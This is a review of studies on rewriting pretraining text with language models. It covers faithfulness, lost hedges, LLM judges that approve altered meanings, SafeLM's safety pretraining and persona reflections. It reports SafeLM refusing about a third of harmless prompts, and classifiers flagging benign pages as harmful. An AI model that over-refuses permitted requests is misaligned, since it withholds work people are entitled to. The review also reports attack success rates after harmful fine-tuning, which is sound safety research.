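A less faithful rewriter sometimes produces a model that scores higher on knowledge tests. In *RePro*'s comparison of 1.4-billion-parameter models, ReWire, the less faithful rewriter, scored best on world knowledge, ahead of both versions of RePro. Huang and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models only on rewrites. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the model trained on ReWire's text answered 31.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 30.7 percent for RePro and 29.7 percent for the original pages. Huang and colleagues suggest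 that ReWire does well on such tests because it expands freely on its sources.

This makes sense given what the tests cover. A rewriter that adds Franz Ferdinand to a page about Gallipoli repeats a fact that examiners often ask about. If it drops the number of families expelled from Marrenfeld, no benchmark will include a question about them. A rewriter can therefore raise the score by replacing rare facts with common ones, even though the new model was least likely to learn the rare facts elsewhere.

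Models trained only on rewrites also tend to lose some ability with ordinary language. In the same 7-billion-parameter comparison, training on RePro's text gave an average of 43.3 percent, compared with 44.8 percent for the original pages. Mixing in original text helped smaller models, but only when Huang and colleagues selected good pages.

### Whether a checker notices that "may" has become "will"

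In an example from *RePro*, rewriting removes a hedge. The original page lists job interview questions, and somebody had answered a programming question with "i THINK", followed by reasoning and a result. The rewritten version keeps the reasoning and the result but drops "i THINK". A quality classifier ranked the original page in the bottom 5 percent and the rewrite in the top 3 percent. The answer is correct, so the added certainty is justified, but the rewriter would presumably have removed the hedge from a wrong answer too.

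Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether language models notice such changes when they check a rewrite. Kaliutau planted one change in each of 80 short passages. Forty of the changes affected possibility or necessity, such as "may" becoming "will". Another 29 affected frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" becoming "all streams", and 11 affected precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent".

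Four judge models then had to say whether each altered passage preserved the source's meaning, so the right answer was always no. Each passage was tested in three ways. In the first test, the planted change was the only difference from the source. In the second, a model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The third used the same reworded passage but gave the judges a checklist, with instructions to check negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causal claims, and to reject any change in certainty.

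| Judge model | Wrongly approved: planted change alone | Wrongly approved: change inside a rewrite | Wrongly approved: same rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45 percent | 79 percent | 24 percent |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 percent | 23 percent | 0 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 percent | 78 percent | 1 percent |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 percent | 35 percent | 0 percent |

All four judges were more likely to approve the same altered sentence when the text around it was also reworded. No judge approved a passage where only that sentence had changed but rejected the reworded version. The judges rejected every version that openly denied what the source said, so they weren't approving everything.

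Sometimes a judge noticed the change and approved it anyway. One passage said people often mistake familiarity for understanding, and the altered version said they always do. DeepSeek rejected this change when it appeared alone but approved the rewrite containing it, calling the difference a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" that didn't affect the overall meaning. With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite because of that word. At least part of the problem is that "preserve the meaning" is a loose instruction, which a model can reasonably take to mean preserving the gist.

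Of 960 planned judgements, 36 were missing or unusable, and only three of the eight planned comparisons met Kaliutau's standards for completeness and controls. But the direction of every effect would hold whatever the missing judgements were. The checklist may make a judge too strict. GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which the only change was a harmless heading, and Kaliutau didn't test how many good paraphrases the checklist would reject.

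Because Kaliutau planted the changes, the percentages measure how often checkers miss them, not how often rewriters make them. The rewriting model was instructed to keep every factual claim and qualification, but in a smaller part of the study, an assistant who reviewed 24 of its rewrites without seeing the judges' verdicts found a possible further change in 20 of them. One rewrite stated an inference about galaxies' halos and filaments as fact. One person's reading of 24 passages is weak evidence, but it suggests that clear instructions don't prevent such changes.

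In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the originals, such as "the treatment helps patients" in place of "the treatment helped these patients". Even when prompted to be accurate, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people.

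Peters and Chin-Yee also counted cases where models turned descriptive findings into recommendations, which they did without being asked for moral or practical advice. A summary has to leave things out, so a full-length rewrite may well distort findings less. But many value-carrying rewrites condense a page into a short lesson, which is closer to summarising than to paraphrasing.

Writers tend to repeat overstatements in their sources. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study of news coverage of health research that had found only correlations. When the university's press release exaggerated the causal claim, 81 percent of news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when the release was careful. A model trained on a rewrite is in a similar position to those reporters, but it can't check the claim with the scientist. If rewriters drop hedges across a whole corpus, the trained model's own wording could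 become overconfident.

### How rewriting shifts a writer's standpoint

A rewriter can also change what a text argues. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' edits with students' own revisions. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised by hand after receiving comments from an expert. Three language models were given the same first drafts and comments, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

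One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to edit only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's reason, so it no longer supports the conclusion that America isn't ready, which Haiku kept. Haiku also removed "perhaps" and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

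The expert's comments may have encouraged some of these changes, because they covered the argument as well as the grammar. But Abdulhai and colleagues report that including the comments made the models' revisions less uniform in direction. The models also changed much more of the wording than the students did. Even when told to make minimal edits, they used 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns and 40 to 87 percent more adjectives.

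Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models often changed a student's conclusion and tended to move the essays towards support for self-driving cars. Their main evidence for a common direction comes from embeddings, in which the students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. This suggests a shared tendency, but embeddings also reflect style, so the distances don't show how often the models reversed an essay's argument.

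They also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a chatbot. Among those who had the chatbot write much of the essay, the share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher than among people without access. Participants chose how much to use it, so people with no strong opinion may have relied on it more. The models leaned to neither side here, although they leaned to one in the self-driving essays. A rewriter's effect on the standpoint of a page therefore probably depends on the subject, and a developer would have to measure it separately for history, medicine or politics.

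van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, looked at where the narrator of a story stands in relation to its events. The study used 300 personal stories, including social media posts and transcripts of people talking. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, which asked the model to improve the story, to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice. That produced 2,700 rewrites.

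van Nuenen reports the changes as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.5 is a medium-sized effect. When the prompt asked for an improvement, phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" and "I now realize" became more common (d = 0.49), as did abstract nouns such as "situation" (d = 0.58). Words that give reasons, such as "because" and "therefore", became less common (d = −0.47), and so did clauses in which somebody does or perceives something (d = −0.31).

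Asking the models to preserve the author's voice brought back nearly all the lost action and perception, but the models still added hindsight and removed causal words. Individual stories vary. When GPT-5.4 rewrote a story about a break-up, for example, it kept the narrator's "what I think" and added a "because".

A rewrite that drops a "because" can lose a fact. If a page says that the council of Marrenfeld expelled the families because they owed money, and the rewrite says only that the families owed money and the council expelled them, the reader has to guess at the connection. Zhu Xi's Outline similarly reported the rebellion against the Qin without mentioning the conscription that led to it. But van Nuenen counted words from a list, and a rewriter can often convey a cause without using any of them.

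van Nuenen concludes that the models mainly changed the stories' style and left their content alone. The evidence is that the embeddings of the originals and the rewrites had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model for some of their analysis and took the movement it showed as a change in meaning. Neither conclusion is safe without a check of individual claims, since a similarity score can easily miss a false one.

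"I now realize" is a factual claim that the narrator understands something now that they didn't understand then. If the author never wrote or implied this, the rewriter has invented a change of mind. Van Nuenen tested modern people's stories about their own lives, not historical documents. If a rewriter did the same to a Marrenfeld councillor's diary, the councillor would appear to look back on the expulsions with an insight he may never have had.

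## Rewriting harmful web text as moral lessons: the SafeLM experiment

The rewriters in these studies added praise, hindsight and certainty that nobody had requested, but in *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues explicitly asked for moral content. They had a language model rewrite potentially harmful web pages as lessons for children, then used the results to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They published their prompts, a sample rewrite and the model's test scores, so outsiders can check each stage for factual distortion.

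### How a web page becomes a lesson

Maini and colleagues started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of pages from 0 (suitable for everyone, including children) to 5 (hate speech, threats or the promotion of illegal acts). Two cheaper classifiers then scored the full corpus: the language model Qwen 2.5-7B, using the same scoring prompt, and a small embedding model trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores. Each page got the higher of the two scores, because the team would rather flag a safe page than miss a harmful one.

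Pages that scored 0 went into the training text unchanged. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters, talks and conversations. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, contains more than 100 billion tokens.

For pages that scored 4 or 5, a model wrote a dialogue in which one person makes a harmful request related to the page and another politely refuses and explains why. LLaMA 3.1 8B then turned these dialogues into web articles with a moral lesson, which Maini and colleagues call moral education. The dialogue prompt specifies a request containing "problematic elements" of the page, and the article prompt specifies a focus on the ethical principle. Neither mentions keeping the page's information. This does little harm if the page consisted of threats, but a factual page that scores 4 by mistake could lose nearly all its facts.

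### Why factual pages score as unsafe

Under the scoring prompt, a page can score 2 or 3 without being harmful in any ordinary sense. It scores 2 if it briefly and indirectly mentions political or religious beliefs or a controversial topic, or if it gives mild medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer. It scores 3 if it briefly mentions weapons, self-harm or a crime. Read literally, these rules would send most political, religious and military history to the rewriter, however accurate it was. The page about Marrenfeld could easily score 2, since it describes a council making families homeless.

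Classifiers also make mistakes, and Maini and colleagues print some from the small models they tried while choosing a scorer. LLaMA 3.1 3B gave a 3 to a climate forecast of 3 percent more rain a year, but 10 percent less in summer, for the Comox Valley in western Canada. The output listed "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity" as the reason. LLaMA 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, which it labeled as suggesting self-harm and exposure to radiation.

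The team didn't use either model to score the corpus, partly because the LLaMA models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that human reviewers had scored 0. But they did use LLaMA 3.1 8B to rewrite pages, which required it to judge which parts were too harmful to repeat. They don't say whether it was also too cautious in that task.

Maini and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers they did use also scored too many safe pages above 0. Minder and colleagues used the released classifier for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* and, to check its high scores, had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore 975 documents that the classifier had given a 5. Claude agreed on only 2.7 percent of them and considered 61 percent benign. Typical false alarms included source code, domain registration records and safety data sheets, which list a chemical's hazards and the first aid for exposure. The SafeLM pipeline would turn a safety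 data sheet that scored 5 into a dialogue about refusing a request.

Claude also gave a lower score to 85 percent of the documents that the classifier had scored 3. Minder and colleagues didn't audit scores of 1 and 2. In their corpus, a broad mix of web text and other sources, the classifier gave 20.6 percent of distinct documents a score from 1 to 3. If FineWeb-Edu were similar, Maini and colleagues would have rewritten about a fifth of it. The real share could be lower because FineWeb-Edu is more selective, or higher because Maini and colleagues also used a second scorer.

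### What the prompts ask for

Maini and colleagues mention 12 prompts and print seven templates. All seven specify readers or listeners of middle-school age, roughly 11 to 14, and require every sentence to be safe even out of context. Five also specify how the text should end. For example, the podcast should end with a positive message, the children's video with an uplifting one, and the conversation between friends with a suggestion to learn more or talk to a trusted adult.

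The rule about sentences causes problems for historical text. "The councillors thought that debtors were no better than thieves" could be an accurate report of an ugly opinion, but someone who read it alone might take it as an endorsement. The rewriter therefore has to drop the opinion, soften it or add a rebuttal. Most of the templates also include an instruction to explain, next to any sensitive idea, why it is sensitive. Descriptions of past wrongs in the rewritten corpus should therefore nearly always come with a moral judgment. A model trained on enough of this text might add such a judgment even when someone asks only what happened.

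Requiring a hopeful ending can also distort the facts. The Marrenfeld page doesn't have one, so the rewriter must supply it. "We should be kind to people who owe money" adds no factual claim, but "the town later learned from its mistake" does.

Most of the templates tell the rewriter to retain the page's main ideas. None mentions names, dates, numbers or words such as "probably", and unlike RePro's prompt, none forbids new facts. Some invite additions. The textbook template suggests including examples, and the template for an inspirational talk asks for "relatable metaphors, stories, or anecdotes".

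Maini and colleagues noticed that facts were going missing and revised their prompts several times. In an early version, they asked LLaMA 3.1 70B to summarise a page's main points and avoid explicit details. They found the results too sanitised, "often skipping critical details in the original text". They then asked the model to rephrase the text with a disclaimer at the start, but the results were wordier and still left out key points.

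Maini and colleagues report that a longer prompt preserved more factual information, but they don't give a count. The prompt asked for a script that a teacher could read aloud to young students with "malleable minds". It told the rewriter to keep as much knowledge as possible and not to eliminate any ideas, but also to use its discretion to filter out harmful content and avoid lines that might be traumatic. These instructions conflict whenever a fact might itself be traumatic. The short "Teacher Script" template in their final list doesn't tell the rewriter to preserve anything.

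They also used GPT-4o to improve the prompts. They showed it a prompt and the resulting rewrite and asked, for example, what was missing and how to limit omissions. None of the questions they print is about whether the rewriter had added anything false.

Maini and colleagues report only one measurement across many rewrites. They counted how often phrases from a long list of harmful ones, such as "commit genocide" and "mob lynching", appeared in the original and rewritten text, and found far fewer in the rewrites. A rewriter that removed a clear description of a historical lynching would improve this measure, although they say the count should not fall to zero, since a lesson has to name what it explains.

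### The Duluth postcard

The paper's sample rewrite starts from a short web page about a postcard showing the 1920 lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewriter turned the page into a conversation between a parent and a child.

| Claim on the web page | Wording in the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The picture is a postcard | "a picture of a postcard" | Kept |
| It shows lynchings | "They were called lynchings" | Kept |
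| They happened in Duluth, Minnesota | "our country" | Lost |
| They happened in 1920 | "a long time ago" | Lost |
| There were three victims | "some people" | Lost |
| The victims were Black | "people who are different from us" | Lost |
| Two are hanging and the third is on the ground | "some people hanging" | Partly kept |
| Postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs in the United States | Nothing | Lost |
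| Not on the page | The people were hanging "from trees" | Added |
| Not on the page | Lynching was often connected to racism and a lack of understanding | Added |
| Not on the page | The killers didn't believe that everyone is equal | Added |

The printed part of the rewrite keeps two of the page's eight claims, partly keeps one and omits five. It contradicts none of them, but it wrongly has the men hanging from trees. The page doesn't mention what they were hanging from, and histories of the lynching report that the mob hanged Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie from a light pole in the city.

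A crowd killed these men on a street in a northern city. The rewriter probably filled the gap with trees because they are part of the most familiar image of a lynching. That image suggests the countryside, and without the words "Duluth, Minnesota" many readers would also assume the South. A key-point test like the one in *RePro* would miss this error, and even an auditor who checked the rewrite against the page would need another source to discover it.

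The lost sentence about souvenirs matters because, if such postcards were popular, many people who never joined a mob must have found them acceptable. In the rewrite, the parent blames "some people a long time ago" who didn't believe in equality. This implies that most people at the time did believe in it, although Southern states still enforced segregation by law. The rewrite correctly adds racism as a cause, but "a lack of understanding" is a mild way to describe it. The rewrite condemns lynching more openly than the original page does, but a reader would learn less from it about how widely Americans tolerated lynching.

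The prompt may explain some of the losses. The parent-and-child template includes an instruction to keep the page's ideas, which could easily be read as leaving out details like a year or a number of victims. The statement that pictures of lynchings were popular would also be hard to make safe out of context.

The conversation continues beyond the excerpt printed in the paper, so later lines may restore some of the missing facts. One example also can't show how often such errors occur. Still, Maini and colleagues chose this one to demonstrate that the method works, so it is unlikely to be among their worst.

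### What the rewrites did for safety

The main measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. After post-training that included examples of refusals, the standard model complied with only 1.6 percent of harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on school mathematics, which weakened the refusals, and tested them again. The table shows those results alongside scores on nine benchmarks of general ability.

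| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning | Average benchmark score | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages, whatever their score | 38.8 percent | 42.8 percent | 35.2 percent |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8 percent | 42.7 percent | 34.6 percent |
| Pages that scored 0, plus rewrites | 33.6 percent | 43.5 percent | 33.0 percent |
| The same, plus refusals and moral education | 23.0 percent | 42.9 percent | 33.3 percent |

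Deleting the flagged pages made the model less safe, and adding the rewrites made it safer than the model trained on the original pages. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding refusals lowered the rate from 33.6 to 25.1 percent, and adding moral education lowered it further.

The SafeLM paper reports that moral education brought the largest gain, lowering the rate to 20.0 percent, but two of its own charts give 23.0. Even a fall to 20.0 percent would be smaller than the fall from refusals. Moral-education articles are the furthest from their sources and probably preserve the fewest facts, and on these figures a developer could leave them out and keep most of the safety benefit.

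The paper's headline result is a fall from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, reported in both the April 2025 preprint and the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025. (The preprint's chart gives 8.3.) Rewriting accounts for only part of the fall, because the team also inserted warning tags into harmful training text and used a procedure called SafeBeam when the model generated answers. At each step, SafeBeam discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a warning tag.

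The gains also depend on the attack. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Attack success rates rose above 75 percent for both SafeLM and a model with ordinary pretraining. SafeLM's rate was still above 60 percent with SafeBeam.

### Whether the model lost facts

Adding rewrites raised the average benchmark score from 42.8 to 43.5 percent, but most of the benchmarks test little factual recall. More than half of the increase came from Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. On MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, all four models scored between 27 and 29 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

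Of the nine tests, TriviaQA comes closest to measuring factual recall, and its score fell from 35.2 to 33.0 percent. Maini and colleagues report no error bars. The standard test set has nearly 18,000 questions, so if they used all of it, the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 2.2 points. But randomness in training can also make two models trained on the same text score differently. The model's download page, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists a single random seed, so each version may have been trained only once.

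Even if the fall is real, SafeLM may have learned fewer facts without learning false ones. A long conversation between a parent and a child may contain fewer facts per token than the page it replaced, and training on these rewrites may have displaced training on denser text.

Maini and colleagues argue that deleting harmful pages would lose more factual knowledge than rewriting them, because training only on safe pages "risks significant loss of factual coverage". Their average scores support this slightly, with 43.5 percent for the model trained with rewrites and 42.7 percent for the one trained only on safe pages. On TriviaQA, however, deleting the flagged pages lowered the score by 0.6 points, and adding the rewrites lowered it by another 1.6.

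Better evidence for their argument comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues. To control every fact in the training text, they invented a medical world in which certain drugs cause certain outcomes, and trained small models from scratch on text about it. When they deleted every mention of a harmful outcome, which also removed ordinary information about side effects, accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46 to 53.89 percent. A filter that removes every real web page about violence or disease could similarly remove much of history and medicine.

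The same experiment suggests that a faithful rewrite can be less safe than deletion. Li and colleagues classed statements as harmful if they named a drug for someone who wants to cause a particular injury. In one version they deleted these statements, and in another they rewrote them to describe the injury as dangerous. They used fixed templates, so no rewriter could garble the facts. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, the model trained on the rewrites complied with 62.0 percent of harmful requests, compared with 43.2 percent for the model trained without the statements.

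A developer may therefore want a rewrite of instructions for poisoning someone to leave out information. This reason doesn't apply to most of the history that SafeLM's scoring prompt flags. For example, learning that the Duluth mob used a light pole doesn't make anyone more dangerous.

The benchmarks would not detect many of the distortions in the sample rewrite. TriviaQA only counts correct answers, so it wouldn't show whether SafeLM had become badly calibrated. None of the nine benchmarks requires the model to describe a past injustice in its own words, a task that might show whether it adds moral judgments or attributes present-day beliefs to people in 1920. Maini and colleagues say their method lets a model learn about events such as the Holocaust "while fully appreciating their tragic consequences", but they report no test of what SafeLM says about any historical event.

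### How often SafeLM refuses harmless questions

A model can also withhold facts by refusing to answer. Maini and colleagues tested for this with 300 requests from PHTest, a set of harmless questions on topics that sound harmful or controversial. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was helpful, unhelpful, or a partial or full refusal. The model with safety pretraining did at least as well as the standard one, and they concluded that it didn't seem to refuse more. (Their introduction is less positive and mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".)

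Minder and colleagues got a much worse result with two other test sets, OR-Bench and XSTest. SafeLM refused 33.2 percent of harmless prompts, while their own models of the same size refused 13.6 to 17.2 percent. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, refusals fell to 17.3 percent, but the model also became easier to attack.

These results are compatible because Maini and colleagues compared two models that had been through similar post-training, which included many examples of refusals. If that training made both models refuse too often, the comparison wouldn't reveal it. The fall to 17.3 percent that Minder and colleagues found suggests that SafeLM's excess refusals came mostly from post-training, though the rewritten pages may have contributed.

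## Leaving the source intact and adding the values beside it

SafeLM's rewriter had to fit the lesson and the information into the same sentences, and it lost information. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder and colleagues leave the page unchanged and add a separate comment with a judgement of what the page describes. If the comment contains only judgement, a developer could teach values without changing any facts.

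### How a comment gets into a page

Minder and colleagues took 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, a public training corpus, and scored its roughly 500 million documents with the SafeLM classifier. They selected every document that scored 3 or higher, plus a random sample of harmless ones with the same number of tokens, for a total of 51.4 million documents.

A language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then wrote a reflection for each document. It worked from a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, harm and honesty, and cited the relevant articles by number. It wrote in the first person, as a reader who pauses partway through the document. This reader is the persona of the title, a consistent character with its own values. The finished assistant is meant to adopt this persona. Reflections average 53 tokens and cannot exceed 128, so they make up only 0.55 percent of the training text.

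The Marrenfeld sentence, with a reflection added in italics, might become "In 1764 the council of Marrenfeld expelled some forty families for unpaid debts, *Forty families lost their homes over money, and I think their dignity mattered more [1.1].* probably on the advice of its treasurer."

The new model learns to predict both the page and the reflection. A special token before each reflection marks the change of speaker, and the same token later opens each of the assistant's answers. Minder and colleagues also made two adjustments to keep the reflections from interfering with how the model learns the page. When the model predicts the words after a reflection, it has no access to the reflection, and it treats those words as if they directly followed the text before the reflection. In the example, it learns to predict "probably" from "for unpaid debts," as it would without the reflection.

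The models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and those with 3 billion trained on all 500 billion. At each size, one model got reflections from the start, another only in midtraining, and a third at both stages. Two others got none, and one of these also learned nothing from the documents that scored 3 or higher. All five then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations in which Qwen answered in the persona's voice.

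### How a comment can misjudge its page

Minder and colleagues keep each page's original wording, but they cap annotated pages at 1,920 tokens to leave room for the reflection. Text beyond that limit is presumably lost, including for the models trained without reflections.

A larger problem is that Qwen reads only the text before the point where its reflection will go. Minder and colleagues pick that point at random, with a probability density that rises linearly from zero over the first fifth of the document and is constant after that. If c is the density over the last four fifths, then 0.1c + 0.8c = 1, so c is about 1.11. About 11 percent of reflections fall in the first fifth of their document, and half fall before the 55 percent mark.

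Suppose a page opens with the traditional story of the Marrenfeld expulsions and ends with a discovery that the families had left by choice. A reflection in the first half would condemn the council for expulsions that, according to the end of the page, never happened. The prompt includes a rule against guessing what comes next, but the rule wouldn't prevent this error, because the reflection would be faithful to everything Qwen had read.

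Minder and colleagues also tried putting reflections at the end of each document. In their smaller models, this slightly improved results on moral dilemmas but clearly lowered the score on their test of following the constitution. A developer who wants the reflection to take account of the whole document might therefore have to accept a weaker effect on values.

Six authors reviewed 83 examples of the reflections and used their reviews to tune the prompt of a judge model, Kimi K2.5, which scores relevance, specificity, use of the constitution, and tone. The judge rejects a reflection that contains invented details or treats news reporting as advocacy. None of the four scores measures whether the reflection's claims about the world are true.

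Minder and colleagues chose Qwen over three other models based on a trial on 5,000 documents, in which the judge accepted 95.4 percent of Qwen's reflections. If the same rate applied to the full set, about 2.4 million reflections in the training text would have failed. The judge agreed with the human reviewers only about 80 percent of the time.

### How the prompt treats history and science

The prompt states that reporting about harm "is journalism" and instructs Qwen to distinguish it from endorsing harm, but requires article citations for both. Qwen must cite the article on serious wrongdoing for a massacre and the one on hate speech for a single passing slur. An accurate account of the Duluth lynching would get much the same article numbers as a page that celebrated it, and only the tone of the comment should differ.

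According to the judge's instructions, these citations give context and are not accusations. The model may still learn to add a moral comment whenever atrocities come up, as a model trained on SafeLM's rewrites might.

The constitution lists slavery among the wrongs "condemned across moral and religious traditions worldwide." That describes the present reasonably well, but it would be false of the first century, when Columella wrote his farming manual. The prompt has no step for checking how old a text is. A reflection on the manual might say "I find it degrading that he made women earn their freedom by having children," which is an honest modern judgment. But it might also claim that Columella ignored what every tradition condemned, which was not true in his time.

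Writing in the first person makes the honest version more likely, because "I find it degrading" shows whose judgement it is. The judge's prompt gives "I encounter a statement declaring Autism a capital crime" as an example of a good opening, which also keeps the claim separate from the speaker. SafeLM's rewrites have no such marker, because the parent who explains the lynching to a child gives both the facts and the judgement.

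Most scientific text gets very little comment. The prompt treats technical content and mathematics as harmless, and harmless text should get one very short sentence saying that nothing is at stake. The article on dangerous capabilities applies to material on weapons or pathogens.

The constitution also has articles on factual accuracy, epistemic honesty and intellectual humility, so a reflection could in principle flag a false or overconfident claim. But the prompt's list of common citations includes none of these articles, and under its rules marketing language does not count as deception. The first document in the public sample, *reflection sample 2k*, advertises a carton-sealing machine that has supposedly "completely changed" how organisations work. The classifier gave it a 0, and under these rules the reflection should leave the claim unchallenged. A wrong date on a chemistry page would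 probably go unchallenged too, and a remark that nothing is at stake might even make the error look correct.

### What the models gained, and whether they lost knowledge

After post-training, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with reflections from the start chose the option consistent with the constitution in 66.7 percent of test questions, compared with 55.2 percent for the ordinary model. It also chose the risky action 18 points less often in dilemmas about AI behaviour. Adding reflections only in midtraining made the model harder to attack but barely improved these two scores. Before post-training, the gap on the constitution test was only 2.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

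The same model ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the ordinary model preferred learning and creativity. "Truthfulness" here refers to choices such as disclosing that a drug trial's results were fabricated, rather than hiding this so that patients can keep the drug. A model that consistently makes such choices can still get historical facts wrong.

Minder and colleagues tested general ability with the following benchmarks.

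| Test | What it involves | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge, multiple choice | Yes | Yes |
| ARC (easy and challenge sets) | School science, multiple choice | Yes | Yes |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | Yes | Yes |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge, open answers | Yes | No |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science, multiple choice | Yes | No |
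| CommonsenseQA | Common sense, multiple choice | Yes | No |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | Yes | No |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | No | Yes |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | No | Yes |

They report broadly similar scores for all five models, at both sizes and both stages. They ran TriviaQA, the main test of factual recall, only before post-training, so the comparison shows little about how many facts the finished assistant can recall. Like SafeLM's benchmarks, these tests don't cover calibration or accounts of historical events.

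The one exception was at the larger size, where the two models with reflections in midtraining scored slightly lower. Minder and colleagues say this may be random variation, or that the model may have used some of its capacity for the persona "rather than factual knowledge." The training schedule could also be responsible. Their last stage concentrated on predicting reflections and ran for 72,895 steps, compared with 25,431 for the other models. But the smaller models had a similarly extended last stage and showed no drop, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation.

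The separation between page and comment also ends in post-training, where the same answer has to provide both facts and values. Qwen's answers in the persona's voice average about 254 tokens, compared with about 397 for the original answers to the same questions. The shorter answers may leave out facts, or only padding. Models trained on the two sets differed by at most 1.6 points in average ability scores, but multiple-choice tests would barely detect missing facts.

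### Which parts of the method matter

In their smaller models, Minder and colleagues changed one feature of the method at a time. In one version, they replaced the reflections with third-person ones that made the same points and cited the same articles. In another, they replaced them with short summaries of each document. Neither model followed the constitution much better than the ordinary one. The benefit therefore seems to depend on who is speaking, not just on having moral comments or extra text in the corpus.

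One model was also trained to predict the reflections on the harmful documents but not the words of the documents themselves. Most of the benefit disappeared. It seems the model had to learn what the documents said to learn much from the reflections. This is encouraging for anyone worried that a model can only gain values by losing facts.

These effects are small, though. At this size, the ordinary model scored 26 percent on the constitution test, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the standard version with reflections scored 37 percent.

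In another experiment, for each of five articles, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training conversation that cited it. The model trained with reflections from the start still cited the missing articles 21 percent as often as it normally did, while the ordinary model never cited them. The first model could only have learned these citations from reflections, which are about half a percent of the training text. The assistant might learn a factual error in the same way if the error recurred in the reflections.

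### Rewriting only the next 128 tokens

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes self-improving pretraining, a compromise between rewriting a page and leaving it alone. The method divides a document into its opening and the next 128 tokens, and a rewriter changes only those 128. The new model still receives the original opening of an unsafe page and learns to continue it safely.

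The rewriter is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with a reward for copying safe passages exactly. By the end of training, its output shared about 98 percent of its tokens with safe originals. In a 128-token passage, the remaining 2 percent is two or three tokens, which is enough to change a date or remove a "probably." For unsafe passages, the overlap was about 63 percent, and the reward was based on quality and safety, with no separate score for preserving facts.

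A judge model then compares several continuations, which can include the original, the rewrite and the new model's attempts. Training moves the new model towards the best continuation and away from the worst. Tan and colleagues used this method to continue pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with separate runs for quality, factuality and safety.

| Model | Factuality score | Safety score |
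|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.3 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary training on filtered web text | 44.0 | 76.9 |
| Quality run on the same text | 43.6 | 84.9 |
| Factuality run on the same text | 57.6 | 85.1 |
| Ordinary training on text selected as unsafe | 40.8 | 75.5 |
| Safety run on the same text | 38.0 | 91.1 |

Tan and colleagues report relative gains over the starting model of 36.2 percent for factuality and 18.5 percent for safety. Compared with ordinary training on the same text, the gains are about 31 and 21 percent.

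The safety run lowered factuality by 2.8 points compared with ordinary training on the same text, but the factuality run raised safety by 8.2 points over the starting model. These results are less symmetrical than Tan and colleagues' conclusion that optimising for safety does not optimise for factuality, "or vice-versa."

This safety run didn't use any rewrites, so rewriting can't have caused the lost factuality. The judge chose from the original passage and 16 attempts by the model. Tan and colleagues trained other models from scratch on rewritten passages, and safety rose from 85.2 to 96.7, but those results cover only safety and quality.

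A fall of 2.8 points is also hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B is much more knowledgeable than the starting model, answering 66.4 percent of MMLU questions correctly compared with 26.4 percent, yet it got the lowest factuality score of all, 26.3. The factuality score must depend heavily on something other than knowledge, perhaps on how a model continues a text.

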